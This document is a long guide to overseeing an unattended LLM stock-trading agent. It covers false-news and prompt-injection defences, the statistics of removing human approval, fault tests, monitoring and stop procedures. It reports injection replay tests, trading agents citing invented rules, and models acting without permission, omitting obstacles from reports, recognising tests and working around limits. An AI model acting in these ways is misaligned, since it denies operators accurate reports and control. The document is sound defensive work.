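A filter that checks only the text can't reliably catch a false report, since it can have the same wording as a true one. Knowing the source helps, but a genuine account can publish a false report. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within three minutes, the S&P 500 index of large US companies lost an estimated $136 billion in value.

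That fall was real, so two independent price feeds would have agreed about it. An agent might then have wrongly taken the fall as confirmation of the story. Traders were selling because of the story, so the price was not independent evidence that it was true.

Hale can keep a news report away from the model until the runner finds a company filing or a second outlet with its own reporting. Ten websites repeating one post still count as one source. The delay would be expensive for a firm that tries to trade within seconds of an announcement. Hale's agent runs only four times a day, so waiting one more cycle for confirmation will usually cost her little. The runner should also take prices and other market figures from its own data and never from an article.

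Returns are a poor test of whether such defences work. *TradeTrap* (2025) fed false news to two kinds of trading agent while leaving prices unchanged. One agent, which adapted its strategy freely, earned 5.26 per cent instead of 11.59 per cent, according to figures quoted by Wang and Saxena. The other followed a more fixed procedure, which kept its returns stable even though its decisions still followed the false stories.

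### How STEWARD separates web text from orders

STEWARD reads news feeds and company filings, and no person approves its trades. Its design keeps the agents that read raw text away from the agent that chooses positions:

1. Only a news agent and an earnings agent read headlines and filings. Their instructions tell them to treat this text as data, leave out anything that looks like an instruction, and flag it in their reports.
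2. They return reports with fixed fields, such as the company, the sentiment and the likely effect. Code deletes a reported news event if none of its keywords or share symbols appears in the source text or the earlier record.
3. The Portfolio Manager, another agent, reads these reports and a short briefing, but never the original headlines. It proposes target positions of at most 20 per cent of the account each.
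4. Code turns the targets into orders and applies fixed risk rules. A separate agent then reviews the plan and can reject it, but it can't approve anything that the rules have blocked.

In STEWARD, a hostile instruction would have to get through every step to become an order. The Portfolio Manager doesn't receive headlines, so an instruction in one can reach it only if the news agent repeats it. Zhang and Li take a simpler precaution for AllPath's nightly review by putting markers around outside text so that the model doesn't mistake it for instructions. Markers are easy to add, but the model can still ignore them.

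Feng and colleagues tested this with recorded inputs from ten mornings. They inserted one hostile item at a time and reran the agent. The three items were a demand for a huge purchase, a wildly promotional headline, and a claim that the safety rules no longer applied.

| Where the hostile text went | Replays | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The news agent's input | 20, with the first two items | The agent left the text out of its report every time |
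| Directly into the Portfolio Manager's input | 30, with all three items | The agent never followed it, and identified and refused it in 23 |

The second row simulates a failure of the news agent, so it tests the Portfolio Manager without its main protection. If the Portfolio Manager had followed the demands, the code would still have discarded the oversized targets.

These are good results from a small test. Even if the 30 attempts had been independent, seeing no failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10 per cent, and they were not independent because they reused the same ten mornings. The test also covered only three items on one configuration. A determined attacker could study the published code and keep changing the text until something worked.

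A larger gap is that the test concentrated on text that gave orders or made extravagant claims. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, ordinary false reports were far more effective than injected instructions. STEWARD's second step doesn't stop such a report, because the code checks only whether the event appears in the source, not whether it happened. The fixed fields may even make the report more convincing, because a doubtful story from an unknown website could reach the Portfolio Manager as "negative, high impact", without the wording or source that might have raised suspicion.

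Hale can build a small version with two model calls. The first reads the news and fills in a form with the company, the date and an event type from a fixed list. It has no access to the account and can't send orders. The runner should add the source to the form, so that the first model can't label an anonymous post as a company filing. The second model reads the forms and the account data, then proposes trades. The form should have no free-text field, because an instruction in the news could reach the second model through it.

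### When to ask a person

Zhang and Li assign arithmetic to code and judgment to people, which is a useful starting point for unusual inputs. Code can establish that two feeds agree or that a share count has doubled. It can't decide whether Hale still wants to own a company that has just split in two. She could use these rules:

| Unusual input | What the runner does first | When it asks Hale |
|---|---|---|
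| A price more than 15 per cent from the last close | Checks for a split, then a second feed | The feeds still disagree after three tries, or the move is real and has no known cause |
| A share split | Compares the notice, the price and the share count | The three don't match by the close |
| A trading halt | Sends no new orders for the share | The halt continues past the close, or the price moves sharply when trading resumes |
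| A spin-off, takeover offer or unfamiliar notice | Saves the notice and blocks purchases of the share | Every time |
| Important news from one source | Looks for a filing or a second report | The news is still unconfirmed at the close |
| Text that gives the agent instructions | Removes the text and saves a copy | It comes from a source she normally trusts, or keeps appearing |

The runner's message to Hale should show both prices with their sources and times, the trading status, any company notice, and the original news text with its source. AllPath's approval screen includes a line on the state of the market, for example that it is closed and an order will fill at the next opening. Hale's advantage over a model is that she can check the company's website or wait. She is no better than a model at judging a story by its wording, and the 2013 hoax fooled plenty of people.

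If she doesn't answer, the block stays in place, but it should cover only purchases of the affected share. The agent can keep trading other companies' shares, and stop orders stay with the broker. Once a second source confirms that the price has fallen, the agent may also sell the affected share without waiting for her.

### The cost of stopping for genuine moves

Real markets produce extreme prices, so any rule of this kind will sometimes block a good trade. Suppose the retailer's shares really fall from $50 to $42 at 10:00, and the agent wants to buy seven. The runner blocks the purchase because the fall is 16 per cent, and Hale doesn't see the message until the evening. By then, she has missed a gain of $35 if the price has recovered to $47, or avoided a loss of $35 if it has fallen to $37.

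The block, like the order limits, shouldn't apply to sales. Blocking them would also let an attacker easily trap her in a position by publishing enough suspicious material to keep the agent stopped. If the agent can still sell, the attacker could only make her miss some opportunities to buy.

The threshold determines how many of these reviews Hale has to do. Twenty permitted shares over 250 trading days give 5,000 daily price changes a year. If 2 per cent of them exceed a 5 per cent threshold, the runner will send her about 100 messages. If only 0.2 per cent exceed a 15 per cent threshold, it will send about ten. At the earlier figure of $3 per review, that costs about $300 or $30 a year. The 2 and 0.2 per cent are invented, and Hale can replace them by counting past moves in her own 20 shares. Extreme moves also come together. In a market crash, all 20 shares could cross the threshold in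 one morning, so the runner should combine them in a single message.

Many small precautions can together lower returns. STEWARD returned 5.0 per cent over its 102 trading days, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 returned 12.4 per cent. A simulation of the positions STEWARD's agents chose, with its own risk review and exit rules applied, returned 12.2 per cent. The paper-trading account had 56 per cent of its money invested on average, compared with 79 per cent in the simulation. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to unfilled orders, purchases that the risk rules reduced, and stop orders that sold during the day. Checks on unusual inputs weren't the main cause, but they too can only remove trades. The same account lost 0.3 per cent during a 24.6 per cent fall in semiconductor shares, mostly because the agents had sold theirs in May.

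Hale should therefore record the price at the time of every blocked purchase and again a week later. If most blocks were responses to genuine price moves that her agent had understood correctly, she can raise the threshold for those shares. She needs a reasonable number of cases first, because a few missed gains in a rising month would make almost any safeguard look too strict.

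## How much evidence justifies removing approval

Too few cases can also mislead an operator who wants to stop approving orders. After three months of trading, Ruth Hale will know a fair amount about whether her agent operates correctly but very little about whether it makes money. It operates correctly if it follows its instructions, the runner sends each order once, and the runner's record matches the broker's. An agent can operate correctly and still lose money on a poor strategy. It can also profit from a fault, for example if the runner buys the same shares twice and their price then rises.

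Approval mainly guards against operational faults, so Hale should base her decision on those. Zhang likewise judges AllPath, the paper-trading agent, only on how it operated, because seven and a half weeks was too short to show whether its strategies were profitable.

### Why a profitable trial proves little

The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to risk. It is a strategy's average yearly return above what cash would earn, divided by the standard deviation of its yearly returns. If Hale's strategy beats cash by $1,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $1,000, its Sharpe ratio is 1.

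A measured average becomes more reliable with time. Its standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, is the yearly standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of years. The t-statistic is the measured average divided by its standard error, so:

t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √years

Researchers often require a t-statistic of at least 1.96. A strategy with no advantage over cash would produce a value at least that far from zero, in either direction, only 5 per cent of the time. If a strategy's true annual Sharpe ratio is 1, its expected t-statistic reaches 1.96 after 1.96² = 3.84 years.

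| True Sharpe ratio | Typical t after 60 trading days | Years until the typical t is 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 15.4 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.0 |

These are typical values, so a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 still has an even chance of falling short after 3.84 years. Hale would have to wait nearly eight years for an 80 per cent chance of success. The formula also assumes that returns in different periods are independent and equally variable. Running more cycles per day doesn't shorten the wait unless it improves the Sharpe ratio.

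In 60 trading days, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would beat cash by $240 on average, with a standard deviation of about $490. It would beat cash in roughly 69 per cent of such trials, compared with 50 per cent for a worthless strategy. A profitable trial is therefore only weak evidence that the strategy works. Hale should still investigate a large loss straight away, because the cause may be a duplicate order or a failed stop.

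### What a run of clean cycles can rule out

Hale has to define what counts as a failure before the trial begins. Her definition covers an order that contradicts the instructions, a duplicate order, an invented reason for a trade, and an unexplained mismatch with the broker's record. It includes bad proposals even if her limits blocked them.

Suppose the agent fails in a fraction p of cycles, and each cycle is independent of the others. The chance of n clean cycles in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

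```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n
```

The last step works because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For Hale, 60 clean days contain 240 cycles, so the bound is 3/240, or 1.25 per cent per cycle. In a year of about 1,000 cycles, a failure rate at that bound would mean about 12 failures.

| Clean cycles | Time at four a day | Upper bound per cycle | Failures a year at that rate |
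|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 weeks | 3.75% | About 38 |
| 240 | 12 weeks | 1.25% | About 12 |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 0.3% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 3 years | 0.1% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but a clean run of this length can't establish that. All 52 of AllPath's nightly reviews finished and produced a readable report, but by the same rule the true failure rate could still be nearly 6 per cent.

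The result also depends on whether Hale counts cycles or orders. If the agent proposed an order in only 80 of the 240 cycles, she has 80 trials of its orders, and the bound is 3.75 per cent per order. The other 160 cycles are evidence that the agent can refrain from trading.

One failure in 240 cycles raises the bound to about 2 per cent. If Hale finds the cause and fixes it, she has changed the system and should start a new count. She shouldn't restart the count without a fix, because an agent that fails in 1 per cent of cycles has a 9 per cent chance of completing 240 clean ones, and with enough attempts it will pass by luck.

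### Cycles on the same day

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but four cycles on the same day share the news, the broker connection and most of the account's holdings. If the 10:00 cycle goes well, the other three probably will too. A more cautious operator would count days instead. Sixty clean days give an upper bound of 3/60, or 5 per cent, on the daily failure rate, which means up to about 12 bad days in a year of 250 trading days. Counting cycles gives the same yearly number of failures, but when counting days, each failure could be a whole day of bad cycles.

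Barton and colleagues had to correct for this in DXAP, their fleet of crypto-trading agents, because positions opened on the same day depended on the same market moves. Treating the positions as independent made the margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. Since a margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, 1,000 positions provided about as much information as 160 independent ones (1,000 ÷ 2.5²). The factor of 2.5 applies to trading returns, and the correction for operating faults could be larger or smaller.

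Counting days only partly solves the problem, because days can also resemble each other. If no company on Hale's list splits its shares during the 60-day trial, the trial won't test how the agent handles splits.

### How low the bound needs to be

The acceptable failure rate depends on what a failure costs. Approving two orders every trading day would cost Hale the $1,500 a year estimated earlier. After 240 clean cycles, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is 12.5 a year. If the agent fails that often and she catches half of the failures, approval prevents about six a year, and it saves money only if each would have cost more than $240.

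With a $600 daily limit and a review every evening, one day's wrong purchases would have to lose 40 per cent of their value to cost $240. So 240 clean cycles are reasonable evidence for ending approval of small purchases. If a failure could cost $2,400, the upper bound on the failure rate would have to be ten times lower to keep the expected loss the same, and that takes about 2,400 clean cycles.

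A wrong sale is harder to include, because Hale's dollar limits don't apply to sales and the potential loss is a price rise she might miss. If a wrong sale worries her more than a delayed exit, she could keep approving sales above a certain size and let the stop orders handle urgent ones.

### Causing faults on purpose

A trial that runs smoothly may never include the faults that matter most. Suppose the connection drops just after an order in one cycle out of 200. There is a 30 per cent chance that 240 cycles will include no such drop, and Hale would then not know how the runner handles one.

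She could instead cause the drop 20 times in paper trading. If the runner handles it correctly every time, the upper bound on its failure rate in that situation is about 15 per cent. The situation arises in only one cycle in 200, so the combined rate is at most about 0.075 per cent per cycle, or less than one failure a year. For this fault, an afternoon of tests gives her stronger evidence than 60 quiet days. The estimate depends on the one-in-200 figure, which she should check against her own connection records.

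Some tests need only one run. If the code always rejects an order above $300, trying $301 twenty times teaches Hale no more than trying it once. Repetition matters when timing or the model's random choices can change the result:

| Test | Number of runs | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| An order above each hard limit | 1 per limit | The runner refuses it |
| Two cycles started together | 20, with slightly different timing | Only one cycle continues |
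| A connection lost after an order | 20, at different moments | The broker has one order |
| A news story containing an instruction | 20, with different wording | The agent doesn't follow it |
| A position already at its target | 20, with different prices and news | The agent proposes no purchase |

The last test targets the misread retailer instruction.

AllPath's history supports this kind of testing. Zhang catalogued 20 defects and incidents, 13 of which an independent reviewer found before release by attacking the system. The reviewer found several of these only by making the failure happen. Another six appeared during operation. Hale can also give the runner a false account balance to test safeguards that ordinary trading may never trigger, such as an automatic return to approval after a large loss.

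A fault test covers only the faults somebody thought of. In AllPath, the operator found strategies that nobody was monitoring, and a test for broken connections wouldn't have revealed them. So Hale also needs evidence from ordinary trading days.

### How DX Terminal Pro prepared for real money

The developers of DX Terminal Pro tested its crypto-trading agents mostly before launch. According to Barton and colleagues, the developers revised the agents' prompt 24 times in about three weeks. They sampled 3,000 scenarios from earlier runs and replayed each with the same market data, holdings, strategy and settings, so any change in behaviour was more likely to come from the new prompt than from different market conditions. They also ran live-like tests in which about 2,000 agents typically made many decisions in sequence.

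These tests revealed that agents were explaining sales by citing rules that nobody had written, such as "Hierarchy rule #2" or "Rule A". Invented rules appeared in 57 per cent of sell decisions. They could persist, because an agent might find its earlier explanation in memory and treat it as an established policy.

The developers removed legal-sounding wording, told the agents that past decisions were context, not precedent, and prohibited invented thresholds and named rules. The share of sell decisions that cited an invented rule fell to 3 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the written reasoning for such measurements, so labelling errors could affect the percentages before and after the change.

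A revision can also create a new problem. After the developers moved the fee sentence to the top of the prompt, fees were the leading reason for 32.5 per cent of the agents' decisions not to trade. The developers then listed the fee beside the tokens' typical daily price moves of 10 to 50 per cent, and the share fell below 10 per cent. Hale should therefore rerun all her replay cases after an edit, including those the edit wasn't meant to affect.

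The developers froze the prompt, model and checks for the 21 days of live trading, so their record describes one system. The tests had not eliminated invented rules or facts, which appeared in 13.3 per cent of live trades at first and 6.1 per cent about three weeks later. These percentages cover all trades, whereas the 3 per cent covers sell decisions, so they aren't directly comparable. Since the prompt and model didn't change, the fall must have had another cause, perhaps a change in the market or in users' strategies.

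Hale can copy the method on a smaller scale. She could replay about 1,000 cycles a night, so 3,000 would take three nights, compared with three years to watch that many live. Replays can expose a misread instruction or an invented rule, but they don't test her broker or connection. She should set aside a few hundred cases and use them only once, after her last edit to the instructions. Otherwise, the instructions may work well on her test cases but poorly on new ones.

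### How much results vary by chance

DXAP's records show how easily an operator can mistake chance for improvement. Barton and colleagues ran setups that differed only by a 15-minute shift in schedule. Three comparisons produced a loss of $88 against a gain of $21, a gain of $17 against a loss of $38, and a gain of $9 against a loss of $75. If Hale moved her first cycle from 10:00 to 10:15 and had a better month, she would have no good reason to credit the new time.

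Byte-identical prompt templates also produced results about $3,500 apart. Barton and colleagues treat any smaller difference between two templates as noise. That amount applies to their fleet, so Hale needs her own measure. Before comparing two versions of her instructions, she can paper-trade two identical copies for a month. If the copies end $150 apart, a new version earning $100 more is not enough to show an improvement. One pair gives only a rough estimate of the usual gap, so several would be better.

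Checking results repeatedly can also mislead. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect, and researchers often treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. One of DXAP's p-values started at 0.0067, rose to 0.19, and later fell to 0.0277. Someone who stopped at the first reading would have concluded that there was an effect. Barton and colleagues retracted three of their results, including two claims that a particular group of agents was the only profitable one. Hale should choose the length of her trial in advance and evaluate it once, but stop early if something breaks.

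Paper trading can also inflate results. DXAP's simulator ignored slippage, and in all 14,596 fills it left out funding, the regular payments that holders of perpetual futures make to each other. Some agents reported funding income they had never received, so Barton and colleagues calculate profits from the fills instead of the agents' reports.

Hale can correct her paper results for trading costs. If each fill is 0.05 per cent worse than the quoted price, two $300 orders a day cost her 30 cents, or $75 a year. That is 0.75 per cent of her account, and a thinly traded share would cost more. She also has to include shares she still holds, because an agent that sells its winners and keeps its losers looks successful if she counts only completed trades.

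A large fleet can reveal unprofitable trading sooner than a single account can. From 8 June to 26 July, DXAP's agents lost $217,000 after fees at a common rate, and they would have lost $148,000 even without fees. Barton and colleagues examined eight trading styles, six templates and nine groups of agents, and found none clearly profitable after allowing for trades made on the same day.

### Changes that void earlier evidence

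A new model, prompt, data source or broker sends the agent back to an earlier stage, but it voids only part of the old evidence:

| Change | What Hale has to test again | What still counts |
|---|---|---|
| Model | All the agent's decisions, including how it reads instructions and news | Tests of hard limits, locks and broker replies |
| Prompt or standing instructions | All the agent's decisions, because an edit can affect unrelated ones | Tests of hard limits, locks and broker replies |
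| Data source | Units, timestamps and missing values, and decisions that use the data | Tests of order sending and stop orders |
| Broker | Order replies, duplicate protection, fills, stop orders and reconciliation | Most of the evidence on decisions, if the model receives the account data in the same format |

A new model may need new instructions even if the old ones worked well. OpenAI suggests revisiting prompts when moving to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation if the user's intent is unclear. That is often helpful in a conversation, but nobody would answer in an unattended cycle, and the runner might record the question as a decision not to trade. OpenAI advises developers to specify the result they want and which decisions need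 the user.

Two models can perform equally well but differ in how consistently they decide. In June, Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded trading situations with three models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. In a related test, each model chose a trade three times in the same situation. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35 per cent of situations, compared with about 90 to 95 per cent for the two Qwen models. A run of consistent decisions from one model would therefore be poor evidence about another. The replay also gave little reason to pay for an upgrade, since it cost $203.61 with Claude Fable 5 and $8.25 with one of the Qwen models.

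An agent may keep following its old instructions after they are changed. In DXAP, one agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and it was still citing that strategy three weeks later. If Hale's runner passes notes from earlier cycles to the model, she should clear any that depend on the old instructions before she tests the new instructions.

A new data source can affect decisions even when all its numbers are correct. DXAP showed its agents a list of the three coins that had risen most. The agents chose the third-place coin about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which wasn't on the list, although the coins on either side of the cutoff were statistically alike. So if Hale changes a news feed to list ten companies instead of five, she should replay the agent's decisions as well as check the feed's format.

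Changing brokers affects the model's decisions less, but it invalidates most tests of the order process. Forty days without errors with a broker that recognises repeated orders provide no evidence of how the agent would perform with one that doesn't.

### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra is a good reason not to assume that a newer model will respect its limits at least as well as the old one. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set.

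The two results may be connected. The model showed less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or giving up before a task is complete. But in some tests it carried on without asking for permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that it sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its scope and letting it work through obstacles.

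A hard limit is an obstacle of this kind. If Hale's runner refuses a purchase because the retailer position has reached $700, a less persistent model may stop, while a more persistent one might instead buy shares in a similar retailer, which her limits allow but her instructions don't mention.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it held back GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on "Blocker Deception". According to the card's overview, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". An agent with this tendency might report that it had rebalanced an account without mentioning that the broker refused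 one of the orders. Hale should therefore take her record of orders from the broker and the runner.

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in live trading. Hale's fault tests should therefore look like ordinary cycles, with the usual amount of data and no label such as "test 14".

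The reports on GPT-6.1 give no failure rates, and the tests weren't about trading. OpenAI also caught the problem before release, so customers never received that model. But a released model can have a similar weakness. In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 to attack software suppliers without authorisation. A newer model may still be the better choice for Hale, but its permissions have to be based on new tests.

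### An evidence file for the unattended schedule

On Saturday 6 March 2027, Hale decides whether her agent can move from watched orders to the unattended schedule. The conditions and form of this stage boundary are the ones she wrote down earlier, and her file contains these invented results:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permission requested | Unattended trading from Monday 8 March to Saturday 3 April, with limits still at $300 an order and $600 a day |
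| System | One model version, one set of instructions, one version of the runner, one broker and the same data sources throughout; hashes on file |
| Trial period | Tuesday 8 December 2026 to Friday 5 March 2027, 60 trading days |
| Earlier failure | On 3 December, after 11 watched days, the runner missed an open order and bought the same shares twice. Hale fixed the code, repeated the tests and began a new count. |
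| Cycles | 238 scheduled, because the exchange closed early on 24 December. The laptop missed two during an update, and Hale halted one on purpose. The other 235 had no failures. |
| Upper bounds | 1.3 per cent per cycle (3/235); 5 per cent per day (3/60) |
| Orders | 82 proposals, all consistent with the instructions. The broker accepted 79. The runner refused two because the price had moved too far and one because the exchange had halted the share. |
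| Reconciliation | The runner's record matched the broker's at all 60 closes |
| Fault tests | 14 faults that only code handles, tested once each; four that depend on timing or the model, tested 20 times each; all passed after the last code change |
| Halt test | At 11:30 on Tuesday 16 February, Hale halted a live cycle and no order followed |
| Not seen in live trading | A share split, a spin-off, or a daily move of more than 15 per cent in any permitted share |
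| Return | A gain of $130, recorded but not used in the decision |
| Conditions waived | None |

The permission would cover 76 cycles. At the upper-bound failure rate of 1.3 per cent, about one would fail. If that failure led to $600 of wrong purchases and the shares fell 10 per cent before Hale sold them, she would lose $60, a risk she accepts.

Before Hale decides, a friend reads the file and asks about the row on events not seen in live trading. The runner has caught splits and extreme prices only in tests, and the first real case could come while Hale is at work. Hale grants the permission but adds a condition. Until she has reviewed one real event of each kind, the runner must block purchases of the affected share and wait for her, even if its checks find nothing wrong.

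## Monitoring, stopping and returning to human approval

On Monday 8 March, Ruth Hale goes to work and her agent trades without her. If something breaks at 10:00, she will find it in her evening review unless an alarm reaches her first. Some faults produce no error message, so she needs a regular check for each of these:

| Possible fault | Check | Hale gets an alarm if |
|---|---|---|
| A cycle didn't run | The runner reports to an outside monitor after every cycle | No report arrives within 35 minutes of the scheduled start |
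| A stop order has disappeared | The runner compares the shares she owns with those covered by stop orders at the broker | Any holding lacks full cover |
| The runner's record is wrong | The runner compares it with the broker's orders, fills and positions | Any difference remains unexplained |
| Alerts don't reach her | She confirms a short summary every evening | Her confirmation is missing at 9:30 the next morning |

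A stop order can disappear even when the runner works correctly. A day stop order expires at the market close, and a broker may cancel a longer-lasting one after a few months or a share split.

### Why silence has to raise an alarm

AllPath's four strategies went unmonitored for days while every page showed them as normal. They sent no stop-loss alerts in that time, just as they would have sent none in a calm week with working stops. Zhang later added a "not monitored" badge, which helps an operator who opens the page, but Hale may not open any page until the evening.

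She can instead expect a message, called a heartbeat, after every cycle and treat a missing one as a fault. Her runner may start a cycle up to 10 minutes late and must finish within 20 minutes of starting, so the heartbeat for the 10:00 cycle is due by 10:30. The monitor calls her phone if the heartbeat hasn't arrived by 10:35.

The monitor has to run on a different machine from the runner, because a laptop can't send an alert while it is asleep. On weekday holidays the runner should still send a "market closed" message, so that a missing message always means a fault. Hale's trial had two accidental misses in 238 scheduled cycles. At that rate the alarm would sound about eight times a year, which is rare enough to investigate every case.

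A heartbeat proves only that the runner finished. On 2 September, wjatx's options agent ran five times in a row without trading because a rule in its written strategy didn't cover the market conditions that day. The agent reported the gap, and the strategy was changed after the market closed. Hale's heartbeat should therefore include the time of the last successful account reading, whether the model responded, and how many orders the agent proposed.

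Her agent made 82 proposals in 235 cycles during the trial. If each came in a different cycle and cycles were independent, the chance of no proposal in any 12 cycles, or three days, would be under 1 per cent (0.65¹²). The real chance is higher because cycles without proposals tend to cluster, but a three-day gap is still worth checking.

AllPath keeps running if a notification fails. This makes sense for a stop-loss, which shouldn't wait for a messaging service, but it could let an agent keep buying when nobody can receive its alerts. Hale's runner makes no purchases until she has confirmed the previous evening's summary. Once a month, she closes the laptop before a cycle to check that her phone rings.

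### Comparing the runner's record with the broker's

Reconciliation starts with simple arithmetic for each share:

```
shares at the last check + shares bought − shares sold
    = shares the broker should show now
```

Suppose the account holds six shares of the retailer, the agent orders six more, and only four fill. The broker shows 10 shares. If the runner recorded the whole order as filled, it would expect 12 and might place a stop order for two shares that Hale doesn't own.

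The runner also has to check that every order in its own record has a status from the broker, and that every order at the broker has an entry in the runner's record. An order without an entry could come from a forgotten runner on Hale's old laptop, or from someone who has stolen her login. The cash should match too, after allowing for dividends, fees and any transfers she made.

In STEWARD's paper account, 180 of 492 orders expired or were cancelled without a fill, so counting every order as a trade would have been wrong more than a third of the time. Feng and colleagues reconcile fills in an evening session, but they report that it ran on only 98 of 102 trading days. Hale's reconciliation therefore needs its own heartbeat to flag missed runs.

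Confusing an order with a trade also caused AllPath's 17-hour misunderstanding. AllPath now labels submission and fill times separately everywhere, including in the text its agent reads. It displays "fill pending" only while it is checking with the broker, and "status unconfirmed" after that. A reviewer found an earlier fix incomplete, and Zhang concluded that software should list a trade under its fill time.

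Hale's runner reconciles before every cycle and again after the close. If it checked only at the close, an error at 10:00 could affect three more cycles. When it finds a difference, it blocks purchases and alerts her. It shouldn't trade to make the records agree, because buying two "missing" retailer shares would turn a bookkeeping error into a real purchase.

### Four responses to a fault

"Stop the agent" can mean four different things, and each can do harm in the wrong situation:

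| Response | What it does | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop new orders | The runner sends nothing more | If this includes sales, the agent can't sell a falling share |
| Cancel open orders | The broker removes orders that haven't filled | Holdings lose their stop orders |
| Close positions | The account sells what it holds | Hale sells at a poor price, perhaps because of a false quote |
| Return to approval | New orders wait for Hale | An urgent sale waits until she answers |

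Disconnecting an agent, which Robinhood presented at launch as the way to pause trading, stops only new orders. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a set of pre-release terms for employees testing its in-app agent, states that disabling the agent "does not cancel, reverse, or unwind" orders Robinhood has already received. Customer terms may differ, but Hale should expect orders already received by any broker to stand unless the broker promises otherwise.

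Suppose the retailer's shares trade at $49.60 at 11:31, and the agent places an order to buy six at no more than $49. Hale disconnects the agent at 11:40. If the price falls to $49 at 14:00, the order can still fill, leaving her with six more shares.

Robinhood lists separate tools for outside agents to read positions, read orders, place orders and cancel them. Disconnecting the agent would remove its access to all of them, so a monitor that relied on the same connection would stop working too. Hale would then have to check and cancel orders in the broker's app. She should practise this beforehand, since Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

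When stopping the agent's orders, the operator should cancel open buy orders and leave stop-loss orders in place. She must then check for partial fills, because a cancelled order may already have bought some shares that have no stop-loss.

Closing positions makes sense when the holdings themselves are the danger. If a fault has left the account with a short position in a stock, for instance, the potential loss is unlimited, and Hale should buy the shares back. But an expired login doesn't make her software shares a worse investment, and selling them wouldn't fix the login.

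There is some evidence on selling everything after a large daily loss. Feng and colleagues backtested STEWARD's risk rules from 2015 to 2026 with a simple strategy that bought recent winners each week. One of the rules sold all holdings at the close after a loss of 3 per cent or more, then bought again the next morning:

| Rules applied | Growth per year | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|
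| All rules | 41% | 33% |
| All except the sale after a 3 per cent loss | 50% | 60% |

The sales almost halved the largest fall but reduced annual growth by nine percentage points. The shares came from a 2026 list, which favours companies that did well, so only the difference between the rows is useful. The strategy also started buying again automatically, which Hale wouldn't allow after a fault. In STEWARD's paper account, the rule never triggered a sale.

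Returning to human approval changes the account least, but it depends on a person being available. In wjatx's contest, answers to the agent's questions took from minutes to an hour, and one measured wait cost about $1,085, roughly 1.1 per cent of the starting balance. A separate program without a language model handled exits between the agent's runs. On 3 September, when model outages ended three runs, that program closed eight positions in fifteen minutes. It needed a broker connection, so it couldn't act during the earlier 90-minute outage, whereas a stop order held by the broker could have.

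If Hale doesn't know what caused an alarm, her default is to block purchases, leave the stop orders in place and require approval for any other sale. Without that approval, a runner with an incorrect record of her positions could sell shares she doesn't own.

### AllPath's drawdown trigger

A drawdown is the fall in an account's value from its highest point so far:

drawdown = (peak value − current value) ÷ peak value

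If AllPath's drawdown passes a threshold the operator set, the agent's nightly changes to its own trading rules need human approval again. The system doesn't sell its holdings or stop trading. The approval requirement stays in place until a person resets the trigger, even if the account recovers.

Hale could apply this to her agent's orders. If she set the threshold at 10 per cent below the account's peak of $10,400, she would have to approve orders again once the account fell below $9,360. She would still have to approve them if it then recovered to $9,800. If approval ended as soon as the account rose back above the threshold, an account hovering around $9,360 could switch between approval and unattended trading several times a week, and a lucky price rise could restore unattended trading before she had finished her investigation.

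If Hale resets the trigger at $9,300 but still measures losses from the old peak, it will fire again immediately. If she makes $9,300 the new peak, the account can fall to $8,370, 19.5 per cent below the original peak, before the trigger fires again. She should therefore also keep the original peak on record and set a second limit, such as a 15 per cent fall from that peak, at which she ends the strategy.

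Zhang reports that AllPath's trigger never fired, so its record doesn't show whether the switch to human approval works under pressure or whether the threshold was sensible. Hale can check the switch with her false-balance test, but the right threshold depends on how much she is willing to lose.

Drawdown is also a poor way to detect operating faults. If her agent spent its whole $600 daily limit on a share that became worthless overnight, the account would fall by about 6 per cent and the trigger wouldn't fire. But a general market fall could set it off while the agent was working correctly. A withdrawal of $1,100 could also set it off, unless the runner adjusted the peak.

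The account value may be out of date. AllPath's report for 8 October warned that its position values looked unchanged since the start of the session and might not include that day's close. A trigger that uses such values could fire a day late.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

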